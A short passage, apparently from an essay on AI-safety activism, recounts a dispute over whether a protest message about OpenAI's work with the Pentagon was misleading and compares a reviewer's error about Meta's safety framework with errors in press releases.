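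Mikhail Samin, who had attended, then argued that even the corrected message was misleading. He wrote that OpenAI was working with the Pentagon's research agency on open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans, while its rules still banned weapons development. Elmore denied that the message was deceptive. She later complained that funders had turned down her grant applications because they disliked protests.

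Mowshowitz's mistake about governance in Meta's first framework did less damage than an error in a press release would. Readers could open the framework and find the section he had missed, whereas an organiser who puts out a wrong press release has to find everyone who repeated it. The rest of his review was just as useful despite the mistake.
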